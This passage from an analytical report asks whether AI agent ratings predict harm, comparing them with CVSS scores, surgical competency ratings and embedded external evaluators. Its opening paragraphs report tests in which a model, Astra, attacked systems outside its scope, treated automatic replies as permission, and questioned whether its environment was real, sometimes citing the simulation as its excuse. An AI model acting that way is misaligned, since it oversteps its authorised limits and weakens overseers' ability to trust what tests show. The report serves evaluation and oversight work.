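Tests of ability are a fairer check of a capability label, and their results match the official order. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra did better than Sol on all three of Irregular's test sets. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes results AISI published in December from tests on a hardened simulated company network. Astra took control of its target in every completed run and Sol in none. The simulated company had no human defenders, so the results show a difference in ability but don't measure how often a real attack would succeed.

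The 29.2% rate doesn't estimate harm in ordinary use either. Souly and colleagues built the scenarios around a kind of failure that had already happened, and they expect OpenAI's safeguards would have blocked much of it. Astra also often reasoned about whether its surroundings were real, and sometimes gave the simulation as its excuse. Souly and colleagues can't say how much this contributed to the gap between the models. The rate could also be too low, since some runs used up their budget before the model finished.

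Small changes in the set-up had a large effect on what Astra did. In the ten scenarios where it had most often gone out of bounds, Astra attempted the full attack in 26 of 50 runs. When the testers added one sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49 runs. A company that deploys Astra may therefore gain as much from clear instructions as from choosing a different model, though nobody has tested this outside the simulation.

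The test also covered only one autonomy level. In those ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission at least once in 82% of runs, and each time it got an automatic message telling it to use its best judgement. It treated this as permission in 44% of runs. Sol never asked. If a person had answered "no" instead, Astra might have done far less damage, and the order of the two models might have changed. A rating for Astra under supervision would need a separate test with people answering its questions.

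### Ratings and outcomes in two other fields

Software security and surgery have compared established ratings with what happened later. The results should lower expectations for new AI forms.

FIRST, the association that maintains CVSS, looked at about 139,000 software flaws published by October 2023 and counted those that attackers were seen exploiting over the next 30 days:

| CVSS score | Flaws | Exploited within 30 days |
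|---|---|---|
| 7 or higher | About 80,000 | 4.0% |
| Below 7 | About 59,000 | 1.2% |

Flaws that scored 7 or higher were more than three times as likely to be exploited as those that scored lower, so the score does help distinguish exploited flaws from unexploited ones. But 57% of the unexploited flaws also scored 7 or higher. This cut-off gets about 0.63 on the measure used above for the company's tiers. A security team that fixed every flaw scoring 7 or higher would fix more than half of all flaws, and 96% of the flaws it fixed would be ones that attackers did not exploit that month.

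In 2014, Luca Allodi and Fabio Massacci compared exploited software flaws with similar ones that attackers had ignored. They found that fixing a flaw just because it had a high CVSS score was no better than choosing flaws to fix at random. However, CVSS is meant to measure how severe a flaw is, not predict attacks. High scores may also prompt faster repairs, which would leave attackers fewer targets and make those flaws look less dangerous than they were.

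FIRST also maintains a system for predicting attacks, and its designers fitted it to records of past exploitation. In the same data, it gave about 3,700 flaws at least a 10% chance of exploitation. Attackers exploited 65% of these flaws, and the group included 63% of all exploited flaws. The 10% cut-off scores about 0.81. An AI rating could improve in the same way, but only if somebody collects data on outcomes.

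Surgical training is closer to the question of autonomy, because supervisors have to judge when a trainee can operate alone. In *Association of Surgical Resident Competency Ratings With Patient Outcomes* (2023), Daniel Kendrick and colleagues compared the ratings that 701 American surgeons received in their last year of training with the results of 12,400 operations from their first two years of practice. Patients had complications in 23% of cases when the surgeon had been rated proficient and 22% when the surgeon had been rated not yet proficient. The death rate was 5% in both groups.

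This could mean that the ratings were unrelated to harm, but something may have masked a link. Hospitals may have given weaker new surgeons more help or easier operations, although the researchers adjusted for differences in patients' risk. All 701 surgeons had also finished their training, so the study left out anyone whom supervisors had held back. A company that tests its ratings only on the step-ups it approved likewise leaves out the ones it rejected.

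Ratings of surgeons can predict outcomes when raters judge the work directly. In a 2013 study by John Birkmeyer and colleagues, 20 experienced surgeons in Michigan each submitted a video of one stomach-bypass operation. At least ten other surgeons rated each video without knowing who was operating. The lowest-rated quarter of surgeons had complications in 14.5% of cases, compared with 5.2% for the top quarter. The study included only 20 volunteers, and surgeons who look skilled on video may have other good habits that explain some of the difference. Still, the study suggests that a reviewer who watches an agent's sessions, without knowing its supplier or who wants it promoted, may learn more than one who fills in a form about its design.

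### Who could see the records

All of these reviews except known-groups checks need records that companies keep private. A company can review its own ratings, but the people who assigned them would prefer a good result. Outside reviewers are more independent but have access to fewer of the records.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's version would let evaluators observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. This differs greatly from testing a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much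 earlier in development. Apollo has a stake in this, since it wants to be one of these evaluators.

Anthropic gave the first details of access in October. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company aims to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. Six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public. Anthropic's other evaluators get less, and SecureBio, for example, needs approval before it publishes.

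This access is probably enough to test Anthropic's ratings of its own internal agents. METR's staff could collect the descriptions from before each internal step-up, have colleagues rate them without seeing the outcomes, and count the later incidents per thousand sessions. They may also be able to compare the errors that monitors stopped with those that got through. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* drew on private information about how developers used and monitored AI internally, although the developers approved what METR could disclose.

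METR can't do the same for Anthropic's customers, because it isn't allowed to see customer data. If the refund shop's agent pays the wrong people, the evidence is in the shop's accounts, which METR will never see. This limit protects the shop's customers, but it prevents embedded evaluators from showing whether ratings predict harm in most deployments.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged. OpenAI and Anthropic both submit to evaluation voluntarily and choose their own evaluators. Anthropic is also paying its first named evaluator, Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group. Accenture's findings could still be right, but a rating review that depends on counting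 harm is better done by an evaluator that doesn't lose business when the count is high.

For each step-up in an ordinary deployment, a trade body, insurer or regulator could collect one row of data from the company, listing the rating before launch, the safeguards, the number of runs, the errors stopped and the harms. Companies would not have to share customers' names or messages. Twenty shops the size of the refund shop would together supply about 1.6 million small refunds a year. Even after some allowance for clustering, that would be enough for the comparison that would take one shop three years. The shops would first have to agree on what counts as a run and a harm. If taking part were voluntary, the shops with the worst records would be the least likely to join. A regulator could make it compulsory but would still have to audit some of the counts.
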